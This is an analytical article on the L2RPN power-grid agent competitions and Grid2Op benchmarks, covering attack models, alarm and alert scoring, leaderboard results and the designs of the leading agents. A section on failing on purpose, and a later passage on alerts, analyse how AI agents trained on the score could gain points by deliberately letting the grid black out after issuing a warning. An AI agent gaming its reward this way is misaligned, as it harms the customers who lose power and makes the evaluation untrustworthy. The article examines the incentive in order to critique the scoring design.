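The organisers dropped the daily schedule and the fixed four-hour length of the 2020 attacks. In Grid2Op's code for the new type of opponent, an attack has a 1 in 240 chance of starting at each step when none is in progress. The average wait between attacks is 20 hours and the average attack lasts four, so there is still about one attack a day. But the chance of an attack starting in the next hour is about 5% whether the last one ended an hour ago or two days ago. About one wait in eleven lasts longer than two days.

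Each attack lasts two hours plus a random extra time that averages another two. More than a third of attacks outlast the four hours used in 2020, so a remedy that was just good enough then might now run out before the attack ends. Marot and colleagues give a maximum of eight hours, but the published code has no such limit, and about 5% of its attacks would last longer.

The opponent still cut one line at a time from the same list of ten, but its code now ranked the lines by current loading and made the most loaded line four times as likely a target as the least loaded. Lines P, Q and R from the earlier example, with loadings of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40, would now have attack probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%, so P replaces R as the most likely target.

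The published code also cancels an attack if any of the ten lines is already out of service, although the programmer wrote in a comment that all ten must be out. If the competition's server ran this version, no attack could begin while one of those lines was out for maintenance, so the test would have excluded some of the hardest situations. An agent could also have avoided attacks by keeping one of the ten lines switched off. The winner probably did not do this, since van der Sar and colleagues report that its rules reconnected disconnected lines.

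### What an alarm cost and when it counted

The organisers limited alarms with an "attention budget", a simple model of how often an agent can interrupt an operator. Without it, an agent could have sent an alarm at every step and never missed a failure. Each alarm uses 1 point of attention. The budget recovers by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3, so the point used by one alarm takes 16 hours to recover. Three alarms in quick succession use up a full budget, which then takes two days to recover completely.

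An alarm counted only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the game over, ideally 35 minutes before. The organisers considered ten minutes too short for an operator to study the problem, and thought an alarm sent more than an hour ahead was not selective enough. They also divided the grid into three regions, and the agent had to name the one where it expected trouble.

Under these limits, guessing rarely works. An agent that ignored the state of the grid and sent an alarm every 16 hours would have a valid alarm for about one blackout in twenty.

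### The formula in the paper and the formula in use

A completed week earned an alarm score of 100. A blackout without a valid alarm earned −200. For a blackout with a valid alarm, Marot and colleagues print a formula in which the score falls in a straight line on either side of the ideal time:

S = 100 × (1 − |L − 35| / 25) × F

L is the lead time in minutes, from the alarm to the game over. F is 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. However, the scores that they report for the two leading agents do not fit this formula. They fit a squared version:

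S = 100 × (1 − ((L − 35) / 25)²) × F

The table compares the two for alarms that named the wrong region, with F taken as two thirds.

| Lead time | Printed formula | Squared formula | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13.3 | 24.0 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 minutes | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 minutes | 53.3 | 64.0 | 64 |
| 45 minutes | 40.0 | 56.0 | 56 |

Grid2Op's code for rewarding alarms squares the timing error too, so the competition almost certainly used the squared version, which penalizes alarms less for missing the ideal time. If an agent sends several valid alarms before a blackout, the best one counts. An alarm that names more than one region gets no credit for including the right one.

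An alarm raised exactly 10 or 60 minutes before a failure, at the limits of the window, gets a timing score of zero under the squared formula, and the code treats that score as no valid alarm. An alarm 10 minutes ahead therefore scores −200, while one 15 minutes ahead scores 24 or 36, depending on the region. Because the simulation advances in five-minute steps, a single step can change the alarm score by more than 220 points.

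### What a week was worth

Alarms could affect the total more than their 30% weight suggests, because the alarm score has a wide range. The next table shows the total for several possible weeks, on the assumption that the do-nothing agent fails after 24 hours. The totals again leave out running costs and changes in demand.

| What happens | Operating score | Alarm score | Total for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
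| The agent completes the week | 80 | 100 | 86 |
| Blackout after four days, ideal alarm | 40 | 100 | 58 |
| Blackout after four days, alarm 20 minutes ahead, wrong region | 40 | 42.7 | 40.8 |
| Blackout after four days, no valid alarm | 40 | −200 | −32 |
| Blackout after 24 hours, ideal alarm | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Blackout just before the end of the week, no valid alarm | 80 | −200 | −4 |

An ideal alarm adds 90 points to the week's total compared with no valid alarm, while raising the operating score from the do-nothing agent's level to that of a completed week adds only 56. So an agent that never acts but predicts its blackout perfectly would beat one that runs the grid almost to the end and then fails without warning.

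A heavy penalty for unannounced blackouts is defensible because an operator who relies on an agent may no longer be following the grid closely enough to step in. But it also means the final ranking could depend on whether a few alarms arrived five minutes earlier or later.

### The leading teams

| Rank | Team | Total | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
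| 2 | SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| 3 | maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| 4 | IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| 5 | lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The winner's total is 0.7 × 59.80 + 0.3 × 51.94 = 57.44, which matches the leaderboard apart from rounding. xd_silly finished almost 10 points ahead of SupremaciaChina, and about 6 of those points came from the alarm score.

Marot and colleagues say the results confirm that teams had enough incentive to work on their alarms. The leaderboard is weak evidence of this, because the five teams rank in the same order on the operating score as on the alarm score. The alarm score also depends heavily on how many weeks an agent completes, since each completed week earns 100 points. An agent that completes 16 of the 24 weeks and never sends a valid alarm gets (16 × 100 − 8 × 200) / 24 = 0. One that completes 20 weeks without a valid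 alarm gets 50, almost as much as the winner.

The agents of xd_silly and SupremaciaChina each completed 16 weeks, so their failures are easier to compare. Both failed in the same seven weeks, and each failed in one more week that the other completed. The table shows the step, out of 2,016, at which each blackout occurred and the lead time of the agent's best alarm.

| Week | xd_silly: blackout | Lead time | Alarm score | SupremaciaChina: blackout | Lead time | Alarm score |
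|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December, first | Step 66 | 10 min | −200 | Step 66 | 10 min | −200 |
| December, second | Step 710 | 45 min | 56 | Step 709 | 40 min | 64 |
| January, first | Step 1,997 | 20 min | 42.7 | Step 790 | 75 min | −200 |
| January, second | Step 678 | 35 min | 66.7 | Step 668 | 45 min | 56 |
| February | Step 22 | 10 min | −200 | Step 23 | 15 min | 24 |
| March | None | – | 100 | Step 1,700 | 10 min | −200 |
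| June | Step 953 | 35 min | 100 | None | – | 100 |
| November, first | Step 1,282 | 40 min | 64 | Step 1,267 | 10 min | −200 |
| November, second | Step 163 | 10 min | −200 | Step 1,656 | 20 min | 42.7 |

xd_silly's agent gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and SupremaciaChina's before four of eight. That is far more than blind guessing would achieve, but the difference between the two agents is a single blackout. Only the June alarm earned full marks. The scores of the other eight valid alarms include the reduction for failing to single out the right region, so an operator who acted on them might have started by studying the wrong part of the grid.

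These weekly scores average 55.4 for xd_silly and 41.1 for SupremaciaChina, both higher than their leaderboard scores. Marot and colleagues do not explain the difference. One more missed alarm would roughly account for SupremaciaChina's gap.

The agents also sent many alarms that no blackout followed. xd_silly's agent averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the days it kept the grid running, and five of them earned points. SupremaciaChina's averaged 0.78 a day, or roughly 105 in total, and four earned points. Some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then overcame, which an operator might have wanted to hear about, and some may have been needless interruptions. The score does not distinguish them, because a completed week earns 100 however many alarms the agent sends.

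### How the agents decided when to warn

xd_silly's agent used Baidu's 2020 network and list of actions, according to van der Sar and colleagues, and added a search for sequences of actions when no single action would solve the problem. Marot and colleagues describe how this worked. A neural network quickly estimated how each action would change the spare capacity on the lines, which let the agent explore combinations of up to four actions before simulating the most promising. If rearranging substations was not enough, the agent tried redispatching, and as a last resort it considered disconnecting lines.

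The search also improved the alarms. The agent sent one only when it had found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload, and it waited at least three steps before sending another.

SupremaciaChina's agent simulated every action on a short list and chose the one that gave the lowest maximum line loading, without planning ahead. Its alarm rules were based on overloads and disconnected lines, and required at least five steps between alarms. The team added a model trained to estimate how appropriate an alarm was at a given moment, and an estimate above 70% could also trigger one. Combining the rules with the model raised the alarm score by a few points on the validation weeks.

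The rules reacted quickly to overloads and used up the attention budget. SupremaciaChina's agent spent 10% of its time with less than 1 point left, too little to send an alarm, compared with 1.5% for xd_silly's agent.

The third-placed team, maze-rl, used a tree search, which simulates many possible futures branching from the present state. Van der Sar and colleagues note that this helps an agent identify critical situations early, and maze-rl based its alarms on the search. Its alarm score was still slightly below SupremaciaChina's, so looking ahead did not guarantee better warnings.

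### Lucky alarms and late ones

In the second December week and the second January week, both agents sent their last alarm 35 to 45 minutes before the blackout. The failures came towards the end of an attack, so the agents had been coping with the lost line for some time. Marot and colleagues found that the agents had "luckily" sent their last alarm at about the right time. Both had run out of attention and would probably have sent another alarm if they could, so the timing doesn't show that they predicted well when they would fail.

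SupremaciaChina's agent was less lucky in the first January week. It again used up its attention budget during a difficult period, but its last alarm came 75 minutes before the blackout and scored −200. Between the alarm and the blackout, it made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its original topology, apparently without a plan. xd_silly's agent got through the same evening with four actions. It kept the grid running until 95 minutes before the end of the week and had enough of its attention budget left to send a valid alarm before it failed.

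The timing of the blackout could affect the score as much as the timing of the alarm. In February, both agents sent their alarm at step 20. xd_silly's agent lost the grid at step 22 and SupremaciaChina's at step 23. Surviving five minutes longer earned SupremaciaChina's agent 224 more points on the alarm score for that week, or 2.8 points on the final total averaged over all 24 weeks. In the second December week, both alarms came at step 701, but the agent that survived five minutes longer lost 8 points by doing so.

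In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the agent had sent a warning exactly 10 minutes ahead of the blackout. Marot and colleagues report that such failures often came right after an attack on a high-voltage line. The simulator's two-step limit on overloads probably explains the timing, since an agent that sends an alarm as soon as it sees the overload does so 10 minutes before the disconnection. If that disconnection blacks out part of the grid, the alarm is one step too late to be valid.

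In the three-line grid, an agent that takes no action to prevent the blackout could still raise a valid alarm after line A is lost. B disconnects about 10 minutes after the first sign of overload, and C, at 1.54 times its limit, disconnects about 10 minutes later, so the alarm comes 20 minutes before the blackout. If C's limit were so low that taking over B's power pushed C past twice that limit, protection would disconnect C immediately. The same alarm would then come only 10 minutes before the blackout, and the agent could not earn points for this more sudden failure by reacting promptly.

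To warn of such a failure in time, the agent would need to send its alarm before the attack. It can simulate the loss of each attackable line and find that one of them would cause a rapid blackout, but it can't know when the opponent will strike. The alarm counts only if the attack hits the dangerous line and begins within a particular period of about 45 minutes. The chance of that timing is about 4%, and with ten lines to choose from, the chance of both is below 1%. Sending the alarm also uses up 16 hours of attention.

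The alarm score gave agents almost no reason to warn that the grid was vulnerable to losing a particular line, which is the warning an operator following the N-1 rule would want. The 2023 competition changed this by tying alerts to the loss of particular lines.

### The same alarm rule with two different agents

The organisers also tested a simple alarm rule. Its first version sent an alarm whenever one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. They paired it with each of two agents, one that did nothing and an expert agent that simulated many actions to find a remedy. Neither agent completed any of the 24 monthly scenarios, so there were 24 blackouts to predict for each agent.

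They then improved the rule by adding an N-1 check, which simulated the loss of each attackable line and sent an alarm if the predicted overload was large enough, unless the agent had sent one recently.

| Alarm rule | Successful alarms, do-nothing agent | Successful alarms, expert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected line and overload | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, with an N-1 check | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

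The passive agent's failures were easier to predict because it never solved a problem, so failure was almost certain once one line was out and another was overloaded. The expert agent relieved some of these overloads, so warning under the same conditions produced false alarms that used up its attention. Its blackouts were also harder to predict because it had already dealt with many of the simpler problems. Marot and colleagues found that most missed warnings occurred because the agent had too little attention left or the grid collapsed too soon after an attack.

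The paper does not explain why the N-1 check helped the do-nothing agent so much more. The check may have given an earlier sign of rising demand. When a grid is slowly becoming overloaded, a simulated line loss will cause problems before any real line exceeds its limit, and the alarm may then fall inside the window. The expert agent could often escape such overloads, so the earlier sign would be a less reliable predictor of its failure.

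The difference would greatly affect the alarm score. The two leading competitors' valid alarms earned an average of 57 points. At that rate, the improved rule would give the do-nothing agent an alarm score of about 25 and the expert agent about −61. The higher score would not make the do-nothing agent a better partner for an operator, since its blackouts are predictable mainly because it does nothing to prevent them.

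Improving an agent can therefore make its warnings look worse. If it learns to survive the failures it used to predict correctly, the remaining failures are the sudden or complicated ones, and the share it predicts falls. xd_silly's five out of eight and the do-nothing agent's 21 out of 24 come from different sets of blackouts. A fair comparison of alarm rules would test each rule with the same agent on the same runs, as the organisers did when they added the N-1 check.

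### Could an agent gain by failing on purpose?

An agent that raised a perfectly timed alarm before a blackout earned the same alarm score as one that completed the week. The operating score was still higher for agents that survived, but in some situations an agent could have expected a higher total by letting the grid fail.

Suppose the do-nothing agent fails after 24 hours and another agent has reached the end of the fourth day. The second agent sent an alarm for the right region 35 minutes ago, and a power line is now about to disconnect. If the agent lets the grid collapse, it scores 58 points for the week, as in the table of possible weeks. If it saves the grid and completes the week, it scores 86. But if it saves the grid now and fails after five and a half days without a valid alarm, its operating score is 60 and its total is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 200 = −18.

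If an agent has a probability p of completing the week, it will score an average of 86p − 18(1 − p), or 104p − 18, by continuing to try. This exceeds the 58 points it would get by causing a blackout only if p is above 73%, so an agent with a 60% chance of saving the week would score better, on average, by causing a certain blackout. If it could expect a valid alarm worth 67 points before half of its later failures, the threshold would fall to about 56%. The scoring would then still favor a blackout in some cases where the agent would probably have kept customers supplied.

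Grid2Op's code gives a blackout the minimum alarm score unless protection equipment has disconnected a line. An agent therefore could not earn a higher score simply by switching off a town 35 minutes after its alarm, but it could still ignore an overload and let the protection equipment disconnect the line.

Marot and colleagues looked for such behaviour in the failed weeks of the two leading agents and found no sign of it. They considered this reassuring for the competition's design, but it is better evidence about those two agents, because their alarm modules were largely separate from the parts that chose actions. xd_silly's agent sent an alarm when its search for a remedy had failed, and SupremaciaChina's learned model judged only whether to send an alarm. Neither agent had an obvious way to learn that a well-timed blackout could raise its score.

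An agent trained directly on the competition's score would have had both an incentive to cause the blackouts it predicted and the means to do so. The organisers could have reduced that incentive by giving a predicted blackout a lower score than a completed week, but this would also have reduced the reward for warning of a blackout the agent could not prevent.

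## The 2022 and 2023 competitions, with larger grids and alerts

For the 2022 edition, RTE and its partners moved the test with an opponent from the 36-substation grid, which had 59 lines, to the full IEEE 118 grid, which had 186. Agents could also relieve overloads by charging or discharging seven batteries. The 2023 edition kept the grid size but let the opponent cut up to three lines at once. It also replaced the 2021 alarms with alerts, in which the agent names the particular lines whose loss it could not handle.

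Checking a larger grid for dangerous failures takes more work. An agent that simulates the loss of every line needs 186 simulations instead of 59, and the number of possible pairs of lost lines rises from 1,711 to 17,205.

### The 2022 score and the organisers' own agent

The 2022 score was again based on cost and ranged from −100 to 100, with the do-nothing agent scoring 0. Serré and colleagues add a fixed price per megawatt-hour for using the batteries.

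The organisers also built an agent for entrants to start from. It reconnected lines by rule and did nothing while the grid was safe. When a line neared its limit, a neural network trained with PPO curtailed wind and solar power or used the batteries. The agent never rearranged a substation, and it scored 26.80 on the test scenarios.

Its best activation threshold was a line loading of 0.99, so the network acted only when a line was within 1% of its limit, which is a purely corrective way to run a grid. Serré and colleagues noticed that the network tended to change many generators abruptly and cause an early game over, so part of the benefit of the late threshold came from using the network less. The result therefore doesn't prove that waiting is a good policy in general.

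They also found that training on all available scenarios gave worse results than training on selected ones, and ended up using scenarios from a single difficult week in February. Training concentrated on hard situations seems to have helped more than training on a realistic mix, although they had not yet tested this systematically.

Another experiment combined 14 trained copies of the agent and simulated each copy's proposal before choosing one. The combination beat the best single copy on the validation scenarios, 23.58 to 22.46, but lost to it on the test scenarios, 24.47 to 26.80. A difference of one or two points on these sets of weeks therefore doesn't reliably show which agent is better.

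### Why search won in 2022

The Austrian company enliteAI won the 2022 competition, after finishing third in 2021 as maze-rl. Its agent adapted AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent.

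While the busiest line is below a threshold, the agent does nothing or moves the grid back towards its original topology. Above the threshold, it builds a search tree from the grid's current state. Each branch is a topology action, and each new node is the simulated state that follows. The agent uses a neural network to choose which branches to try first, and the search gradually shifts towards branches that have led to good states. The search stops early once it has found enough states from which the grid would run safely for a while without further action. The agent then takes the action that leads to the longest survival found in the tree.

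In the original AlphaZero, the same neural network also estimates how good each new node is. Dorfer and colleagues replaced that estimate with a simple assumption, that the reward r_t in the new state will stay the same for the next h steps:

ν_t = r_t + γ r_t + γ² r_t + … + γʰ r_t

Here ν_t is the estimated value of the state and γ is the discount factor. The reward is based on the total overload, so a state with no overloaded lines gets a good value even if the loss of one line would start a cascade. Dorfer and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a grid changes little within a few steps, except for unforeseeable events, which a learned estimate could not predict either.

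An agent can prepare for an attack without knowing when it will come. At any moment, it can simulate the loss of a line and check whether the grid would cope, which is known as an N-1 check. Dorfer and colleagues mention that the component that determines whether the grid is safe could include such a check, but the version they describe uses present line loadings. The winning agent planned several moves ahead on the assumption that no lines would fail, and dealt with each failure after it happened.

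The runner-up simulated every action on a list of 314 and used mathematical optimisation for redispatching. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the team also tried reinforcement learning but could not get a better result. The third-place team used no learning. It drew up 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatching, none of which rearranged a substation, and at each step its agent took the one that most reduced the highest line loading.

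These results suggest that the test mainly rewarded using an accurate simulator to find a remedy for the present overload. Learning could speed up that search, but two of the top three agents did not use it. The third-placed agent also did not use busbar splitting, the kind of action RTE had most hoped agents would use.

Redispatching, by contrast, featured in all three, although Huawei's agent had finished second in 2020 without it. The winner used redispatching only when topology actions were not enough. Dorfer and colleagues found that topology actions reduced the average amount of redispatching needed by 60%, which would be very valuable to a real operator.

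Agents could rearrange substations as often as they liked without losing points, as long as the flows stayed within their limits. TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), a set of slides from a session for grid operators and entrants, lists fewer topology changes among the aims of the Dutch operator TenneT, along with solutions that operators can understand.

### Sorting the failures on the 2022 grid

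In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) examined how agents fail on the 2022 grid. They collected about 40,000 data points from runs in which one of three agents failed to keep the grid running. Using a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases without predefined categories, they found five distinct types of failure.

They then trained five kinds of model to recognise the types in advance. The best was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. It picked the correct class in 82% of cases and correctly predicted whether the grid would survive or fail in 87%.

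Those results are useful to developers, who could find out which type of failure an agent is prone to and train it on similar cases. They would be less useful in a control room, where failures are rare. Suppose the model is right 87% of the time, both for states that lead to failure and for states that do not, and one state in 100 leads to failure. Among 10,000 states, it would catch 87 of the 100 dangerous ones but also give 1,287 false warnings, so only about one warning in 16 would be correct. The 2023 alerts partly avoid this problem because the organisers judged them only when a line was lost.

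### Three lines at once, but only certain lines

RTE and the Paris region, Île-de-France, ran the larger of the two 2023 competitions. They adjusted the generation on its grid to match a possible French energy mix for 2035. Grid2Op provides 832 one-week scenarios for this grid, equivalent to 16 years.

The organisers divided the grid into three areas, and the opponent could cut one line in each at the same time. In return, an agent could rearrange one substation and switch one line per area in each step, instead of one of each on the whole grid. Artelys counts about 75,000 topology actions. If they were split evenly among the areas, an agent choosing one in each would have almost 16 trillion combinations. Agents could also see forecasts for the next hour, up from five minutes in earlier editions.

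The opponent could still attack only a few of the grid's lines. Grid2Op lists 22 attackable lines, 20 of which also go out of service for maintenance, much as in 2020. With one line taken from each area, these 22 lines allow at most 392 different triple attacks, whereas the full grid has more than a million combinations of three lines.

The rule also made triple attacks less severe than they sound. In the three-line grid, losing A and B together leaves C at 1.54 times its limit, and no rearrangement can help because only one path remains. If the three lines belonged to the same area, the opponent could never make that attack. The 2023 competition therefore tested whether an agent could handle up to three separate problems at once, more than whether it could survive several failures on one corridor. A storm or fire can take out neighbouring lines together, so the competition left out an important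 kind of real-world failure.

### What an alert is worth

Unlike the 2021 alarms, an alert is conditional. The agent names a line to warn that it would probably fail to keep the grid running if that line failed now. The organisers assess the alert only if the opponent then cuts that line.

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the following default values for an attack on a single line.

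| What happens in the hour after the attack | The agent had named the line | The agent had not named the line |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| A blackout | +2 | −10 |

An agent that completes the scenario receives 1 more point at the end. At all other steps, the reward is zero.

The three-line grid, with the city drawing 200 MW, can illustrate each case. Suppose an agent has not learned to split the city's substation. It raises an alert for line A, and the opponent cuts that line. The cascade blacks out the city about 20 minutes later, within the hour, so the alert is correct and earns 2 points.

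If the same agent had not named A, it would have lost 10 points for a missed alert. To make up for that, it would have to survive ten attacks on lines it had not named.

Suppose a better agent knows how to split the substation but raises an alert for A anyway. After the attack it makes the split, and the grid survives the hour. The alert was therefore false, and the agent loses 1 point. It would have earned 1 point if it had relied on the split and raised no alert.

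The values determine how sure an agent should be before it sends an alert. If p is the probability that losing the line would cause a blackout within the hour, the expected rewards are:

- with an alert: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1
- without an alert: −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p

Alerting is better when p is above 1/7, about 14%. An agent that follows this rule will give false alerts for many lines whose loss it would probably survive. That is reasonable if a missed warning is far more harmful than an unnecessary one, but operators would need to know that an alert can mean a risk of only one in seven.

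There is no direct penalty for sending an alert. The code has no attention budget like the one in 2021, and an alert for a line that the opponent doesn't attack has no effect on the reward. But the alert must be part of the agent's last action before the attack appears. An agent that named A ten minutes earlier and then withdrew the alert gets no credit, so agents have to repeat an alert at every step while the danger lasts.

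Oddly, under the one-hour limit, an agent that hasn't named the line keeps its 1 point for handling a long attack if it survives for an hour and loses the grid five minutes later. The attack is outside the window by then, and the blackout itself adds a reward of zero.

When the opponent cuts several lines at once, the reward depends on the share of them that the agent had named.

| Lines named, out of three attacked | Grid survives | Blackout |
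|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −10 |
| 1 | +0.33 | −6 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −2 |
| 3 | −1.00 | +2 |

If one of the three line losses causes the blackout and the other two are harmless, an agent that names only the dangerous line would lose 6 points, while one that names all three would gain 2. A grid can also survive losing any one of three lines but fail when it loses all three. An agent cannot report this, because it can name individual lines but not combinations.

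RTE (2023) published an example agent that uses a simple method to send alerts. At every step, it simulates the loss of each attackable line together with its planned action, and ranks the lines by the number of overloads that follow. It then sends alerts for lines in the worst 30% of the ranking whose loss would push some line to at least 99% of its limit. This method is close to the N-1 check that operators use.

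But the example agent does not simulate how it would respond to losing a line. It would name A whether or not it knew the split, although it would fail only if it didn't. The method measures how well the grid is prepared, while the reward also depends on whether the agent can recover. To give better alerts, the agent would have to simulate the loss, search for a remedy and name the line only if it found none. That takes much more computing time, especially for combinations of lines.

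An agent trained on this reward could also learn to let the grid fail after an alert. After the opponent cuts a line that the agent named, the agent gains 2 points if the grid blacks out within the hour and loses 1 if it survives. Surviving still earns more in total if the agent can expect to handle at least three more attacks without false alerts, since each brings 1 point and completing the week brings another. The incentive to let the grid fail is strongest late in the week, when few attacks remain and a blackout lowers the operating score only slightly.

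These values are for the training reward. For the ranking, the organisers' code uses a separate alert score, which it multiplies by 100 and sets to a minimum of −300 per scenario. The examples above show what the alerts were meant to encourage, but they do not convert directly into leaderboard points.

### How the weights decided the ranking

The total score in 2023 combined three parts, and the competition's scoring code (RTE, 2023) sets their default weights at 0.6 for operation, 0.25 for alerts and 0.15 for the use of renewable power. The operation score reuses the 2020 formula, and the renewable score falls when an agent curtails wind or solar output. Artelys published results for the top three agents, including its own, without naming its two rivals.

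| Agent | Operation | Renewables | Alerts | Published total | Total without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 | 64.96 | 66.24 |
| Contender 2 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 | 64.11 | 69.16 |
| Contender 3 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 | 65.58 |

The default weights reproduce the published totals. For Artelys, 0.6 × 61.52 + 0.15 × 85.10 + 0.25 × 61.13 = 64.96. The same calculation gives 60.82 for Contender 3 and 64.12 for Contender 2, which differs from the published total by 0.01 because of rounding.

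The last column leaves out the alert score and rescales the weights for operation and renewables to 0.8 and 0.2, which keeps their ratio the same. Contender 2 would then lead by almost 3 points. It ran the grid slightly more cheaply or for slightly longer than Artelys's agent, and it wasted much less renewable power. Artelys finished ahead because its alert score was 12 points higher, which was worth 3 points in the total.

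Contender 2 would also have come first if alerts had counted for less than about 19% of the total. The right weight depends on how much an operator values a warning compared with lower costs or less wasted wind power, so no measurement can determine it. The total scores alone, 64.96 for Artelys and 64.11 for Contender 2, don't show that the two agents had different strengths or that a small change in the weights would reverse their order.

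Artelys takes its alert score as a sign that its agent could predict its own failures. A high alert score can also come from surviving more attacks, since a stronger agent has fewer failures to predict. But the two leading agents had almost the same operating score, so better alerts are the likelier explanation. Artelys does not explain how its agent decided which lines to name in its alerts.

It does describe how the agent chose its actions. One component decides whether to intervene, based on present or forecast line loadings. A neural network, trained in stages much like Huawei's in 2020, then proposes a topology action. If that is not enough, an optimisation program searches for redispatching that relieves the overload with the least cost and carbon emissions, first in the present topology and then in the best alternatives proposed by the neural network. Another component undoes earlier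 changes when conditions allow, and can do this in one area while the agent deals with an overload in another.

### Two competitions and two reported winners

Sources disagree about who won in 2023, partly because there were two competitions. Van der Sar and colleagues name a team called LJN as the winner and put Artelys second, under a heading that refers to TU Delft. But TU Delft's slides, which come from the organisers of the Delft competition, give a different result:

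| Rank in Delft | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BYZ-UCSC | 58.98 |
| 2 | ACT SMART | 54.44 and 52.01 |
| 3 | Hybrid Agent | 42.44 |

Neither LJN nor Artelys is among them, so the survey appears to have attributed the results of the Île-de-France competition to the wrong contest. The Delft event was smaller, with 12 teams and a first prize of €1,500. It used the 2022 grid, which had no alerts, so its scores cannot be compared with the totals Artelys reports. The third-placed team included Chauhan and Baranwal, who had developed PowRL.

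The organisers' pages do not give the Île-de-France result. L2RPN's *Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, the home page of the series, covers nothing after 2022. Artelys reports that its agent came first on the private leaderboard, which ranked agents on the hidden test scenarios. It repeats this claim in *Using Reinforcement and Optimization for grid operation* (2024), an abstract for a conference in Toulouse.

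Artelys does not claim to have won the prize, which was worth up to €500,000 according to the news item *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"* (2023). The two accounts would both be correct if the region awarded the money to LJN for reasons other than the test score, but that is only a guess. The table of scores supports Artelys's place at the top of the leaderboard.

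LJN's agent also builds on the approach that Huawei's agent introduced. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the team used three Teachers to shorten its list of actions. Two resembled Huawei's, and the third looked for actions to take before a possible attack to reduce its effect. Huawei's published method did not provide for such preventive actions.

### The same agent on a more realistic simulator

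Until 2023, the competitions tested agents on the simulator they were trained on. That year, in a separate track of the Île-de-France competition, entrants built their agents with a simple grid simulator, and the organisers tested them on a more realistic one that the entrants had not seen. The agents could then retrain on a few scenarios from the new simulator. The organisers compared each agent only with itself and left the alerts out of the track's score.

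Artelys's agent scored 66.24 on the original simulator, which matches the no-alert total calculated above. On the new simulator it scored 61.74, a drop of 4.50 points, or about 7%. Retraining raised the score to 63.29, recovering roughly a third of the loss.

Artelys calls the agent robust because the drop was below 10%. But the 4.50-point drop is larger than the 3.58-point gap between the best and worst of the top three agents on the same measure. Artelys gives no transfer results for the others, and if they lost less, the ranking on a realistic simulator could have been quite different.

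The combined score also doesn't show what went wrong, which would matter a great deal to an operator. If the agent used as much renewable power as before, its operating score must have fallen by 5.6 points, from 61.52 to about 55.9. The agent could have blacked out the grid in more weeks, failed earlier in the weeks it would have lost anyway, or spent more on redispatching.

Leaving out the alerts removed the part of the score that had put Artelys first. An agent that chooses alerts by simulating line losses depends on its simulator's accuracy. If the simulator predicts no overload after a loss that would overload the real grid, the agent does not name that line in an alert when it should. The track did not measure how often this happened.

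## Research benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, with and without attacks

Since the last competition in 2023, researchers have continued to test new agents on Grid2Op and the competition grids. With no organiser to set the rules, each team decides how long its runs last, how many it uses and whether an opponent cuts lines. These decisions can affect an agent's published survival rate more than the agent's design does. The clearest evidence is an experiment in a 2025 survey by van der Sar and colleagues, which tested the same agents with and without an opponent.

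### One set of agents, two tests

The experiment used a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, and each run lasted 28 days, or 8,064 steps. The baseline agent is a neural network trained with PPO. It acts when a line passes 95% of its limit, choosing from 133 substation arrangements, and a fixed rule reconnects lines. Van der Sar and colleagues trained one version without an opponent and another, called PPO*, against an opponent. They trained five copies of each from different random starting points and averaged the results over about 100 held-out scenarios.

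The baselines are the do-nothing agent and a greedy agent. The greedy agent uses no learning and simulates all 133 actions, then takes the one that leaves the lowest maximum line loading. The table also includes PPO with an activation threshold of 99%, the best threshold found for tests without attacks.

| Agent | Runs completed, no attacks | Time survived, no attacks | Runs completed, attacks | Time survived, attacks |
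|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 0% | 20.9% | 0% | 1.9% |
| PPO* (trained with attacks) | 35.4% | 57.9% | 0% | 5.7% |
| PPO (trained without attacks) | 78.6% | 87.3% | 0% | 4.7% |
| PPO, 99% threshold | 92.6% | 97.1% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 0% | 9.0% |

The greedy agent completed every run without attacks, but no agent completed a run with them. Under attack, the baseline PPO agent kept the grid running for about 32 hours on average. Raising its threshold had added 14 percentage points to its completion rate in the easier test, but extended its survival under attack by less than half an hour.

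Training with attacks helped PPO* last only about seven hours longer than PPO under attack, and PPO* did far worse than PPO without attacks. In earlier experiments on other grids, such training had improved agents both with and without attacks. PPO* also used slightly different training settings, but these explain little of the drop in performance, because an agent trained with the same settings but without attacks survived 84.5% of the time. A likelier reason is that an agent that usually fails on the second day gets very little training on the rest of the month. Training PPO* five times as long did not help.

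### Was the attacked test survivable?

Van der Sar and colleagues took their opponent from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*. It attacks twice a day, each time disconnecting one line for four hours, chosen with equal probability from a list of five. A line is therefore out a third of the time, and an agent has to survive 56 attacks to complete a run, compared with about seven in the 2020 competition.

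At two attacks a day, the do-nothing agent faced about one attack before it failed, the baseline PPO agent two or three, and the greedy agent five. If every attack is equally likely to end the greedy agent's run and nothing else can end it, failing at the fifth attack on average implies an 80% chance of surviving each one. The chance of surviving 56 in a row, or 28 days of attacks, is 0.8⁵⁶, about four in a million.

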